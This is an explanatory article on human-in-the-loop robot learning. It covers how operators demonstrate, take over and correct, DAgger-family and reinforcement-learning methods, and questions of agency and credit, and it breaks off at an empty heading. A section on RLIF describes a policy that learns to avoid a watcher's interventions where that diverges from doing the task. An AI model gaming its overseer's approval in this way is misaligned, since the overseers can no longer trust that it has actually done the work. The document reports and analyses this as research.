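# Human operators in the robot-learning loop: where the agent ends and whose goals the robot pursues

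## How people take part in training and running a robot

Human-in-the-loop robot learning is a way of training robots in which a person stays involved while the robot practises. The person may demonstrate the task, judge whether an attempt succeeded, or take control when an attempt goes wrong. A learning program then uses records of the practice and the person's input to improve how the robot moves. Researchers often use the method for manipulation, which is work with arms and grippers, because an untrained arm can practise for hours without completing the task. Some companies also plan to keep people available to take control after training ends. But when a person and a learned program both contribute to a movement, it is not obvious what produced the movement or whose purpose it served.

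The example used from here on comes from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in which Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a robot arm to pick up a loose USB cable, plug its connector into a computer motherboard and let go. They named their system HIL-SERL. An operator, meaning a person who can drive the robot directly, watched the arm practise and could take over with a 3D mouse, a knob that the hand pushes, lifts, tilts and twists. In the set-up of *Static Is Not Enough* (2026), a comparison of such devices, software turns the knob's six axes of movement into small changes in the gripper's position and angle. Driving a robot this way is called teleoperation, and it can also be done with a virtual-reality controller or a second arm.

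### The basic terms

The *state* is the information the robot has at a given moment. In the USB task, it consists of images from two cameras on the wrist and one at the side, the gripper's position and speed, the forces on it, and how far its fingers are open. An *action* is one command to the arm, which receives ten a second. Each command combines a small shift and turn in any direction with "open", "close" or "stay" for the fingers. The *policy* is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns states into actions. If the gripper holds the connector a centimetre to the left of the port, a good policy would output a move to the right.

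The *reward* is a number that scores each step. Luo and colleagues gave a positive reward once the connector sat fully in the port and the gripper had let go, and zero before that. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so as to make the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

In this formula, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $H$ is the last step. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below one (0.98 for the USB task), which makes earlier success worth more.

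When the reward comes only at the end of an attempt, a *value function* provides guidance along the way. It is a learned estimate of how much future reward follows from a situation or an action. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and the policy always succeeds three seconds after starting from a straight grip. Discounting over those thirty steps gives that position a value of $0.98^{30}$, or about 0.55. If the connector sits crooked in the fingers, so that half the attempts fail and the other half take six seconds, the value is about 0.15. The learning program can therefore rank the straight grip above the crooked one while the plug is still in the air.

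A policy can also be learned from demonstrations. In this method, also called imitation learning, a person performs the task many times and a program fits a policy to the recorded pairs of state and action. According to the paper on *LeRobot* (2026), an open-source library for robot learning, this means that nobody has to design a reward and the robot does less risky exploring. A researcher told Michigan Public (2025) that a task takes 50 or 100 repetitions, while an interviewee in Scientific American spoke of hundreds. HIL-SERL uses both demonstrations, which record how a person moved, and reinforcement learning, which scores outcomes.

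### One training session

People make several choices before the arm moves. Luo and colleagues picked the task and defined what counted as finishing it. They placed the cameras and cropped the images to the part of the scene they thought mattered. They chose how much the starting position would vary, which for the USB task was two centimetres in each horizontal direction and ten degrees of rotation. For grasping tasks, they added a small penalty on gripper actions to discourage needless opening and closing.

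The operator spends about the first five minutes showing what counts as success, teleoperating the arm through the task and pressing a button on the 3D mouse when the plug is in. This typically yields about 200 images from the moment of success, labelled 1, and 1,000 other images, labelled 0. A small network, the success classifier, learns to reproduce these labels, and from then on its output is the reward. For the USB task, the classifier used only the side camera and matched the human labels on 96 per cent of test images. *Dual Franka PICO Collection and DAgger*, RLinf's guide to a robot-learning toolkit, describes a set-up in which the labels for success and failure come from a foot pedal rather than a network.

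Next the operator demonstrates the whole task 20 times, choosing the route, the grip and the speed. Luo and colleagues assume about ten seconds per run, so this takes under four minutes of teleoperation, plus the time to put the cable back. In the insertion experiments of *PAKT* (2026), the operator could also guide the arm by hand, keeping both hands out of the wrist cameras' view so that the operator did not appear in those images.

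Practice then begins. For the USB task, it lasted two and a half hours, with each attempt limited to 120 steps, or twelve seconds. The policy controls the arm while the operator watches. When the operator uses the mouse, their commands replace the policy's. This period is a takeover, and each action the operator supplies during it is a correction. The system stores data from both the policy's and the operator's control, uses it to update the policy, and sends the new version back to the arm. This repeated cycle is the learning loop.

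The operator decides when to step in and for how long. Luo and colleagues took over often and at length in the beginning, then less often and more briefly. They found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left the robot to explore. They warn against long takeovers that repeatedly carry the attempt to success, because these inflate the value function. Other operators may work differently. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and they tended to step in when progress stalled. Measured against a reference for the best possible play, the human action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, so a correction is a person's opinion about what to do next and not necessarily the right answer.

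After every attempt, someone or something has to put the cable back. The run lasted 50,000 recorded steps and each attempt took at most 120, so there were more than 400 resets. Luo and colleagues write that the operator reset the USB task by hand, although their table of settings lists a scripted reset. Whoever resets the cable decides which starting positions the policy practises from.

Researchers usually measure progress by the intervention rate, the share of time steps in which a person controls the robot. In the tasks whose curves Luo and colleagues show, this rate fell to zero by the end of training. They then tested the USB policy in 100 attempts without human intervention, and all 100 succeeded, giving an autonomous success rate of 100%. A policy whose parameters no longer change, as in this test, is called a frozen policy.

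Sessions have since become shorter but still follow much the same order. In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) also started from 20 demonstrations on a USB task, and their robot reached 99 per cent success after 30 minutes of practice with interventions. HIL-SERL took about five hours in their laboratory, twice as long as in its inventors' laboratory, which suggests that the set-up and operator matter as well as the algorithm. Few studies can separate their effects. In the *PAKT* experiments, one trained operator gave every demonstration, made every intervention and knew which method was being tested.

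### Four roles

The session above shows one way to divide the work between person and machine. Three others are in common use, and they differ in when the person acts and whether the person's command reaches the motors.

In relabelling, a person corrects the robot's actions after it has run on its own. For example, the arm may have jammed the connector against the edge of the port. The person goes through the recording and attaches a better action to the situations in it, such as backing off and turning two degrees. The arm never carries out that action during the recorded run, so it affects only what the policy does in future.

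An operator takes over while the robot is running, and either the operator or the policy has full control at any moment. In *RaC* (2025), a method for teaching robots to recover from mistakes, the arm follows the operator's hand while the operator holds down a button on a handset, and follows the policy when the operator lets go. A log of the button shows when each was in control. Several competing algorithms differ in how they use these periods for learning.

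Shared autonomy removes that clear record by blending the person's command with the machine's in each movement. For example, the operator pushes the connector towards the port while the policy straightens it, and the arm makes a movement that neither commanded alone. Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023), in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, describe the common design, in which an "arbitration function" determines how to combine the two signals. *SAPS* (2026) applies the idea to large pretrained robot policies by mixing live teleoperation into their output, and reports less human effort and shorter completion times on tasks that need precise movement. The line between shared autonomy and takeovers is not sharp. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes CR-DAgger, a system in which operators add small continuous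 corrections while the policy keeps running, and the corrections become training data.

A supervisor watches the robot and may take over, but does nothing most of the time and may never intervene. For example, *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) equips an automated laboratory with a 3D mouse so that an operator can guide the robot arm through recovery tasks. The operator clearly controls the arm during recovery. It is harder to say who controls it during the long uneventful period beforehand, when the arm moves on its own but a person could stop any of its movements.

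One person may fill all four roles in an afternoon, so the roles describe what someone is doing at a given time, not a type of worker.

### The work as a job

Laboratory operators are usually researchers, but in industry driving robots has become a paid job. *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the work of Fernando Flores, a senior robotic pilot at Encord, a San Francisco company that records and sells movement data. Flores can spend eight hours a day making a pair of robot arms pour a cup of coffee, tipping the coffee back into the pot and starting again. A colleague plugs cables into a replica of a data-centre rack all day, which is similar to the USB task. Encord charges clients up to 1,000 dollars an hour for such data, according to the Miami Herald's version of the story.

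The reporting also shows operators making choices that a description of the algorithm would leave out. Flores deletes the record when the coffee spills, and she moves the mug and rearranges the counter to create new difficulties. A policy that copies this data will be trained on many kitchen arrangements but few accidents. HIL-SERL's operators keep failures, because the success classifier needs examples of them and the reinforcement learning algorithm learns from them.

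Operators can control robots remotely, even from another country. Tutor Intelligence, a company with a 100-robot training facility in Massachusetts, has operators in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston. Gatsby, a cleaning service in San Francisco, cleaned an American home with a humanoid robot controlled by a teleoperator in Mexico. Encord's co-founder Ulrik Hansen expects robots to need human help even after training, because robots at work "will need some exception handling when they get things wrong", and the company is planning a centre for people who would step in.

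### What acts, and whose goal it pursues

When the connector slides into the port, there are three candidates for the agent that put it there. The first is the policy, which is the learned rule by itself. The second is the robot, which includes the arm, its cameras and motors, and the policy that runs on it. The third is the coupled system, which is the policy, robot and operator taken together while they influence one another.

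Engineers already have names for most of these. Yousefi and colleagues, who work on tree-harvesting machines, call anything that can make decisions an agent. They count two agents, the human and the "autonomous agent", and treat the robot as the physical thing that an agent operates. They also name the combinations of the autonomous agent with the robot, the human with the robot, and all three together. These names keep a design tidy, but they settle by definition whether making decisions is enough to be an agent, which a philosopher would want to argue about.

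The USB results also support more than one interpretation. Luo and colleagues' algorithm never succeeded on the three other tasks where they tried it without demonstrations or corrections, but nobody touched the mouse during the final 100 USB attempts.

The second question is whose goal the movement serves. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a new textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), defines autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its surroundings and "to act in pursuit of its objectives without direct external guidance". For the USB arm, it is not clear what "its" refers to. People chose the task. One of them pressed a button to mark success, a classifier learned to reproduce those labels, and training pushed the policy towards whatever the classifier labelled a success. An operator who takes over may want the plug in the port, or may only want to teach the policy something.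 The frozen policy still puts the connector in the port without a reward signal. Plugging it in might then be the policy's own goal, or the policy might have no goals and only carry out those of the people who trained it.

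## Corrections that become training data

The 20 demonstrations that open a session on the USB task all end with the connector in the port. A policy that copies them has examples mostly from the positions a competent operator passes through. If the connector drifts two millimetres to one side on the way down, it may reach a position that no demonstration covers. The policy has little data for choosing its next action there, and a bad action moves the connector even further from the recorded positions. Roboticists call this compounding error. Corrections are the usual remedy because they add examples from the positions that the robot gets into by itself.

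### Why copying fails

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out how fast the damage can grow. They consider a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. They write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$, and $J(\pi^*)$ for the expert's. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, measured in the situations that the expert visits. Then

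$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square arises because the policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps if the policy never returns to states like those in its training data.

Now suppose the expert labels the situations that the policy itself reaches, and $\epsilon$ is the error rate in those. The bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

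where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert controls every step after it.

At ten commands a second, a ten-second task has $T = 100$. If one action in a thousand is wrong ($\epsilon = 0.001$), copying could add as much as $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$ units of cost, out of a possible 100. Under the second bound, the added cost is at most $100 \times 0.001 \times u = 0.1u$. These are worst cases, but the quadratic growth does occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which each prediction depends on the one before. For the same $T$ and $\epsilon$, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, whereas multiplying the error rate by the number of steps gives only 0.1.

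The improvement depends on several assumptions. The factor $u$ stays small only if the expert can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes. If the connector falls behind the motherboard, one wrong action ruins all the remaining steps, $u$ approaches $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first. A low error rate is also harder to reach when some of the situations are odd positions the policy got itself into. The guarantee for the full training procedure adds a constant that does not grow with $T$, and it may need a number of training rounds that grows roughly with $uT$. It also requires a strongly convex loss function, which neural networks generally lack. For a modern robot policy, the theorem gives a reason to expect corrections to help but does not guarantee how much.

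### Labelling what the robot did

Ross and colleagues named their procedure DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. An expert performs the task, and a program fits a policy to the recording. The policy then runs, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The program adds these pairs of situations and actions to the earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. In the basic version, the expert's actions after the first round serve only as labels and never control the robot.

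"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tests DAgger on two video games. In a racing game where the kart can fall off a floating track, a policy that copied a person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. Policies that copied it often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position missing from the expert's play. DAgger's early policies got stuck there too, which added the position to the training data, labeled with the right button presses.

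Unlike a planning program, a person cannot label every situation equally well. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by watching what their last movement did. When the car ignores the steering wheel, the driver loses that feedback and the labels get worse. Ross and colleagues also allow a mixed version, in which either the expert's action or the policy's is carried out at each step, chosen at random with weighted odds. To a driver this can feel like a lag in the controls, which makes people drive differently. Kelly and colleagues compare this with flying, where a pilot who senses reduced control over the aircraft may overcorrect and cause oscillations.

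### Taking over

Their solution, human-gated DAgger or HG-DAgger, gives the person full control for as long as they want it. The policy drives until the person judges that the car has left the set of safe situations. The person then steers back to safety and returns control. In symbols, the action at time $t$ is

$$\pi_i(x_t) = g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t) + \bigl(1 - g(x_t)\bigr)\,\pi_{N_i}(o_t)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human, $\pi_{N_i}$ is the current policy, and the gate $g$ equals 1 when the person considers the situation unsafe and 0 otherwise. Only the steps with $g = 1$ join the training data. The formula gives the person the full state $x_t$ and the policy only an observation $o_t$, since people perceive things that the robot's sensors miss. An operator may therefore correct the arm because of something the policy has no means of detecting.

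Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. All the methods began with 10,000 labelled steps of human driving and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the policy's share of control grew. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the copying policy left the road six times and collided once. DAgger left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that the real-car test was too small to support strong statistical conclusions.

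DAgger's guarantee assumes a label for every situation the policy visits, but a takeover begins only after someone notices trouble, so the steps that led to the trouble get no label. Learning from takeovers also depends on an operator who can spot danger and react in time.

In *I3L* (2026), Ai, Luey and colleagues tested whether corrections teach more than extra demonstrations do. They used eight tasks and three types of robot, including a two-armed wheeled robot that prepared breakfast bowls. Each base policy received either 100 more demonstrations or 100 episodes with corrections, collected in four rounds with retraining after each. From the episodes with corrections, they trained only on the takeovers, as in HG-DAgger. Average success without human control rose from 25.6 per cent to 58.3 per cent with the demonstrations and to 93.9 per cent with the corrections. On a simulated task of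 opening a fridge and picking up a radio, the extra demonstrations lowered success from 39.6 to 30.4 per cent, while the corrections raised it to 90 per cent.

This strongly supports the idea behind the second bound, though the comparison matches the number of episodes but not the human effort. Someone had to watch every correction episode in full, and Ai and colleagues measured only the time spent controlling the robot, which fell by 72 per cent between the first round and the fourth.

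Corrections can also contain information that some demonstrations lack. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), Liu, Tao and colleagues recorded people doing household tasks with sensor-equipped grippers on their hands and no robot present. These recordings capture positions but not forces. To press on a surface, a robot must be commanded to a position slightly beyond it, but the recorded motion stops at the surface. Corrections made through the robot include those commands. On two tasks with heavy contact, two rounds of correction raised average task progress by about 73 percentage points.

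The operator's device affects the corrections too. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (Yan, Gongye and colleagues, 2026) criticises 3D mice and similar controllers for sending only relative movements, which makes it hard to combine long reaches with fine adjustments. The resulting demonstrations are jerkier and harder for a policy to learn from. The paper's alternative is a small arm that follows the robot while the policy runs, so the operator's hand is already in the matching position at takeover. The software halves the hand's movements for insertion tasks and doubles them for carrying objects. Someone who seats a plug with this arm will probably record a different action as correct from someone who uses a 3D mouse, even if both intend the same thing.

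### Handing control to the person

In HG-DAgger, the person has to keep watching the robot. Robot-gated methods instead use a program to decide when to bring the person in, which matters when one person supervises several robots. The program needs some measure of whether the policy can handle the current situation.

One common measure uses an ensemble, meaning several networks trained on the same task. The more their proposed actions differ, the less likely the situation is to resemble the training data. Kelly and colleagues call this difference "doubt". They build on an earlier method, EnsembleDAgger, which lets the policy act only while doubt stays below a threshold but offers no way of choosing that threshold.

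Kelly and colleagues derived a doubt threshold from the moments when people took control. They recorded the policy's doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the entries, when the policy was closest to its final form. They then started the finished policy in simulated situations above and below this threshold. When it started above, it collided about 12 times as often and left the road about 20 times as often as when it started below. They used the threshold only to assess the policy, although it could also trigger a request for help.

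*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) estimates both novelty and risk, so the robot can request help in a familiar situation if it is dangerous. Ai and colleagues describe two related methods. SafeDAgger trains a separate classifier to judge safety, and LazyDAgger reduces the number of switches between robot and person. Frequent switching is also Kelly and colleagues' main objection to robot-gated control, because it brings back handovers that the person did not choose.

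A more basic weakness is that networks with similar training can agree on a wrong action. The program then registers little uncertainty and doesn't request help, so no correction enters the training data. A person watching the robot could catch such an error but might miss others that the ensemble would flag.

### What to do with the robot's own actions

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot does by itself, which is 90 per cent of the recording in a 120-step attempt with a 12-step takeover. Much of the discarded data may be good, so several methods keep it and adjust how much each part counts in training.

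IWR, or intervention-weighted regression, balances the two kinds of data during training. If the program draws half of its examples from takeovers, each of the 12 human steps in this attempt appears nine times as often as each of the 108 robot steps. The policy still learns to imitate its own earlier actions, but they no longer outweigh the corrections. Sirius, a later method, also uses the timing of the takeover. An operator who grabs the controls has presumably just seen something go wrong, so Sirius reduces the weight of the steps just before the takeover. Other methods turn this implicit judgement of the robot's actions into a reward.

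Ai and colleagues compared four ways of using such data on two simulated tasks. A person decided when to take over and return control, but a script with access to the simulator's state made the corrective movement, which kept the quality of the corrections steady. Each method collected 100 correction episodes over four rounds with its own policy. The residual method left the original policy frozen and trained a second network to adjust its actions. Each figure is an average success rate from 250 attempts.

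| Training data or method | Fridge and radio | Picking strawberries |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy before corrections | 39.6% | 53.2% |
| Demonstrations and takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Everything, including the robot's own actions | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Everything, weighted by the Sirius scheme | 71.6% | 78.8% |
| Frozen policy plus learned adjustments (residual) | 19.6% | 46.8% |

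Training on "everything" is risky because it keeps the robot's own actions. It did about as well as HG-DAgger on the fridge task, but on the strawberry task it left the policy far worse than before anyone had corrected it, probably because the policy learned to repeat its own mistakes. It is unclear whether the task or the policy made the difference, since the fridge task used a large pretrained policy and the strawberry task used a smaller one trained only on task data.

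In *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026), Li, Della Santina and Kober found a similar pattern with a simulated teacher on five tasks. When each method collected its own data, their versions of IWR and Sirius did worse on all five tasks than a method that ignored the robot's own actions. One explanation they suggest is that a poor action may not be bad enough to trigger a takeover.

### RECAP: labelling every action good or bad

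In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence presented RECAP, another way to use the robot's mistakes, in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). RECAP trains the policy on both good and bad actions and labels which are which. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

The labels come from a value function. Each step costs one point, a successful finish costs nothing, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. People judge whether each attempt succeeded. The value function learns to predict the remaining total, so for an attempt on course to succeed it is roughly minus the number of steps left. To score an action, the program looks at what happened over the next 50 steps, or one second:

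$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $V$ is the value function and $A_t$ is the advantage, or how much better things went than expected. Suppose the value function predicts 400 steps to completion, and one second (50 steps) later it predicts 320. The advantage is $-50 - 320 + 400 = 30$, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the second prediction were 380, the advantage would be −30.

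Actions above a threshold get the label "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as positive. The policy receives the label as part of its input during training, so it learns which movements go with each label. When the robot works, the program supplies the positive label.

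Amin and colleagues mark every action from a human takeover as positive, whatever the value function would predict. They call this reasonable "if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions", but nothing in the procedure checks whether the corrections are good.

Amin and colleagues do not fully believe the assumption. They write that a takeover disrupts the task, that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality, and that corrections do little for subtle qualities such as speed. They rely on corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it might not find alone. In the *Q-OIL* experiments, many corrections were no better than the robot's own action, yet RECAP's rule would have marked them as good. A policy can tolerate some mislabeled corrections if their errors point in different directions, but it will learn an operator's consistent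 bad habit.

Amin and colleagues trained robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. For espresso and a varied load of laundry, training on data from the robot's own practice and from corrections more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90 per cent on every main task except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

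It is unclear how much of this came from the corrections, because the espresso policy trained on 429 episodes with corrections and 414 without, and the published comparisons do not separate their effects. For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues used no corrections, partly because the policy had become almost as fast as the people supervising it. Two rounds of practice still raised completions per hour by 50 per cent. In another test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without interventions, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test, so the result cannot show how much corrections contribute.

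### Relabelling old runs with a newer policy

Li and colleagues' own method, SeRA, goes back to recordings of the robot acting alone and replaces the old actions with those of a policy trained on later corrections, without anyone having to review the recordings. They reason that the later policy may act well in situations that an earlier policy handled badly.

The program runs the policies saved after later training rounds on each old situation, and it needs at least ten such policies. If their proposed actions agree closely, it accepts the latest policy's action as the new label. If they disagree, it rejects that step and the rest of its short action sequence.

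SeRA treats the new label as approximate, because agreement does not make it correct. It accepts any action that is no further from the new label than the robot's original action was. For example, if the robot moved 4 millimetres left and the newer policy proposes 6 millimetres right, the gap is 10 millimetres, so anything from 4 millimetres left to 16 millimetres right is acceptable. Human corrections get a narrower range, a tenth of the gap or less. Training on many overlapping ranges gradually narrows the policy's choice of action.

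Both precautions mattered on a simulated assembly task. SeRA reached 98.9 per cent success with both in place. Success fell to 9.5 per cent without the agreement check, and to 36.3 per cent when the policy had to match the new labels almost exactly.

Li and colleagues then had a real robot pick two tomatoes from a plant and put them in a bowl. Every method had the same human corrections and training time. SeRA succeeded in 80 per cent of 20 trials, against 40 per cent for the method that ignored the robot's own runs. Relabelling accounts for only part of this gain, because a version that used human actions in partly corrected sequences but did no relabelling reached 60 per cent. The difference between that version and SeRA is four trials out of 20, which could easily be luck, so the simulations are better evidence for relabelling.

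### Whose work the policy contains

Training changes the policy's weights, the numbers inside the network, which don't record whether the operator or the robot supplied each action. The experiments still give some idea of what each contributed.

The robot's actions create the situations that need correcting. Ai and colleagues compared 100 correction episodes collected from one fixed policy with 100 collected over four rounds of retraining. The second approach raised success from 80 to 90 per cent on the fridge task and from 89.2 to 92.8 per cent on the strawberry task. The same script made the corrective movements in both cases, so the gain probably came from the situations in which the corrections took place, which the policy in control had largely determined. The size of the gain is uncertain because the 80 per cent figure varied by about 15 points between test runs.

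An operator who corrects a robot decides what counts as right, and operators differ. Ai and colleagues had three operators supervise a robot that hung mugs on a rack. In the first round, two of them controlled it about 16 per cent of the time and the third almost 35 per cent. They may have had different standards, or the third may have taken longer over each correction. Either way, their policies were trained on different data.

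This division of labour has exceptions. People also influence which situations arise by how they reset the scene and by taking over. In SeRA, a newer policy extends people's judgement to situations they never labelled.

Even so, neither the operator nor the policy could easily have produced the data alone. A skilled operator rarely jams the connector against the edge of the port, so their demonstrations seldom show how to free it. A policy that only imitates can jam it many times without learning what to do next. After training on operators' corrections of these failures, the robot may back off, turn the plug two degrees and try again. The T-shirt result shows that a person can contribute even less of the movement. After the initial demonstrations, the policy improved through its own practice, and people only judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

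## Interventions as reward, and who gets credit for a rescue

HG-DAgger and its successors learn from what the operator does during a takeover. The timing of the takeover can be a more reliable signal, because noticing a mistake is often easier than fixing it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies this driver learns to brake at the last moment rather than avoid such situations. Their method learns from the timing of the intervention and does not assume that the braking was good.

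### A penalty for needing help

In RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), a person watches while the policy runs. If the person takes over at step $t$, the program gives the policy's last action, at step $t-1$, a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0, including the steps the person controls. The person can keep the controls for a few steps or hand them straight back. The program adds all the steps to a growing dataset, updates the policy by reinforcement learning, and runs it again. The highest possible total reward is zero, which the policy gets only if nobody takes over, so training pushes it to make takeovers rare.

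This works only if people step in more often when the policy is doing badly. Luo, Dong and colleagues write the assumption as

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a_{\text{person}}) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a_{\text{policy}}) + \delta \\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ is the person's estimate of how well things will go after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\delta$ is the shortfall they will tolerate. With $\beta = 0.95$, a typical setting in the simulations, the person misses one bad action in twenty and interrupts one acceptable action in twenty. The formula separates judgement from skill. Someone may see that a plug is crooked without being able to straighten it with a 3D mouse.

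The simulations used trained programs of varying skill in place of people. The table gives success rates for turning a pen in a robot hand, and scores for walking and hopping on a scale where a reference expert scores 100.

| Task and skill of the simulated person | RLIF | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen, 10% | 64 | 29 | 9 |
| Walking, 110% | 109 | 54 | 58 |
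| Walking, 20% | 103 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopping, 110% | 109 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopping, 15% | 108 | 25 | 20 |

The imitation methods get much worse as the teacher's skill drops, while RLIF's scores barely change on walking and hopping. With the best walking teacher, however, HG-DAgger scored 113, slightly above RLIF, when the teacher took over at random and controlled 85 per cent of the steps. Imitation works well if the teacher is good and supplies enough examples.

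Luo, Dong and colleagues also tested RLIF with a real robot arm and a human operator, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. After 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95 per cent success rate.

Their theory points the same way. Let $V$ be the expected total of the true task reward, which the program never sees. Then

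$$V^{*} - V^{\text{RLIF}} \le \min\{V^{*} - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^{*} - V^{\text{person}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $V^{*}$ is the best possible result, $V^{\text{person}}$ is what the person achieves at the controls, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ is what someone would achieve by acting on the person's judgement. The rate at which the policy's actions differ from theirs is $\epsilon$. DAgger's bound has the same last term, but the first is always $V^{*} - V^{\text{person}}$. RLIF can therefore benefit from a person who judges better than they drive. These are upper limits on the shortfall, so they do not prove that RLIF wins on every task.

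### Doing the task or satisfying the watcher

RLIF's reward is based on whether a person takes over, not on what happens to the peg or the cloth. Whether a policy that avoids takeovers also does the task therefore depends on the person watching.

When the watcher is reliable, the two goals can lead to the same behaviour. Luo, Dong and colleagues tested this on a grid of 36 squares, where a good policy had to follow one route from corner to corner. The program received only the interventions, and its policy matched the best one along the route, but its value function differed from the true one. An observer therefore couldn't tell which reward had trained the policy by watching it follow the route.

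When the person watching judges poorly, the goals diverge. In another experiment on the walking task, Luo, Dong and colleagues varied the simulated person's judgement separately from the person's skill at the controls.

| Skill at the controls | Poor judge (10%) | Fair judge (60%) | Good judge (110%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110% | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| 20% | 34 | 67 | 103 |

A good judge who could hardly make the robot walk trained a better policy than a poor judge who was an expert at making it walk, although the poor judge's score of 79 varied by about 50 points between runs. The walking scores in the comparison with DAgger all came from the good judge, so they show RLIF under favourable conditions. It is unclear whether the poor judge's policies learned to satisfy that judge or failed to learn from confusing penalties.

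If a distracted supervisor looks away, every step gets a reward of 0, exactly as if the robot had performed perfectly. A nervous supervisor who grabs the mouse whenever the arm speeds up would train a slow policy. If a plug resting on the port looks fully inserted from where the supervisor sits, RLIF has no way to distinguish it from one that is.

The watcher is only one source of information about the task, though. When the simulated person took over at random, the penalties carried no information about good behaviour, yet RLIF still averaged 91 on hopping. This is probably because the starting data for that task contained 50 recordings from an expert. The program gave every step in them a reward of zero, as if nobody would ever have interrupted. On the pen task, which also began with 50 expert recordings, RLIF succeeded only 35 per cent of the time with random takeovers.

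RLIF therefore trains the robot to gain the watcher's approval, or at least to avoid their intervention. This amounts to training for the task only where the watcher's judgement is sound.

### A separate signal for success

HIL-SERL, which Luo and other colleagues presented a year later, takes its reward from the success classifier and does not penalize takeovers. During a takeover, the program records the operator's action instead of the one the policy would have chosen.

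The program stores the recordings in two buffers. One starts with the 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other starts empty. The program adds the operator's corrections to both buffers but the policy's own steps only to the second. It draws half of each training batch from each buffer, which gives the operator's steps extra weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 4,000 steps and the other holds 20,000, the program draws each correction six times as often as each step by the policy.

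A network called the critic learns the value function, written $Q(s,a)$ for action $a$ in state $s$. For each recorded step, the program moves the critic's estimate towards a target:

$$\text{target} = r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a'), \qquad a' \text{ chosen by the current policy}$$

The program then adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. The next action, $a'$, comes from the policy even if the operator was in control at that point in the recording.

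Luo, Xu and colleagues trained HIL-SERL on twelve tasks and reached 100 per cent success on all twelve. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for eleven tasks and six hours for fitting a timing belt onto its pulleys. The policies were also faster than those trained by imitation, averaging 6.7 seconds on the USB task compared with 13.4. This is because discounting favours early success, while an imitator keeps roughly the operator's pace.

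They compare the 100 per cent with an average of 49.7 per cent, which they attribute to HG-DAgger. That average covers all twelve tasks, but only ten used HG-DAgger, and those ten average 54.2 per cent. For the other two, the comparison policy only imitated demonstrations, 50 for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and 200 for flipping an object in a pan.

Those two tasks are also weak evidence about the value of intervention. HIL-SERL used demonstrations and no live corrections for Jenga, and it learned the flipping task perfectly without corrections. Two assembly tasks provide better evidence. When Luo, Xu and colleagues replaced the corrections with a larger set of 200 demonstrations, success fell from 100 to 48 per cent for inserting a memory card and from 100 per cent to zero for fitting a car dashboard panel.

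### One rescue in ten steps

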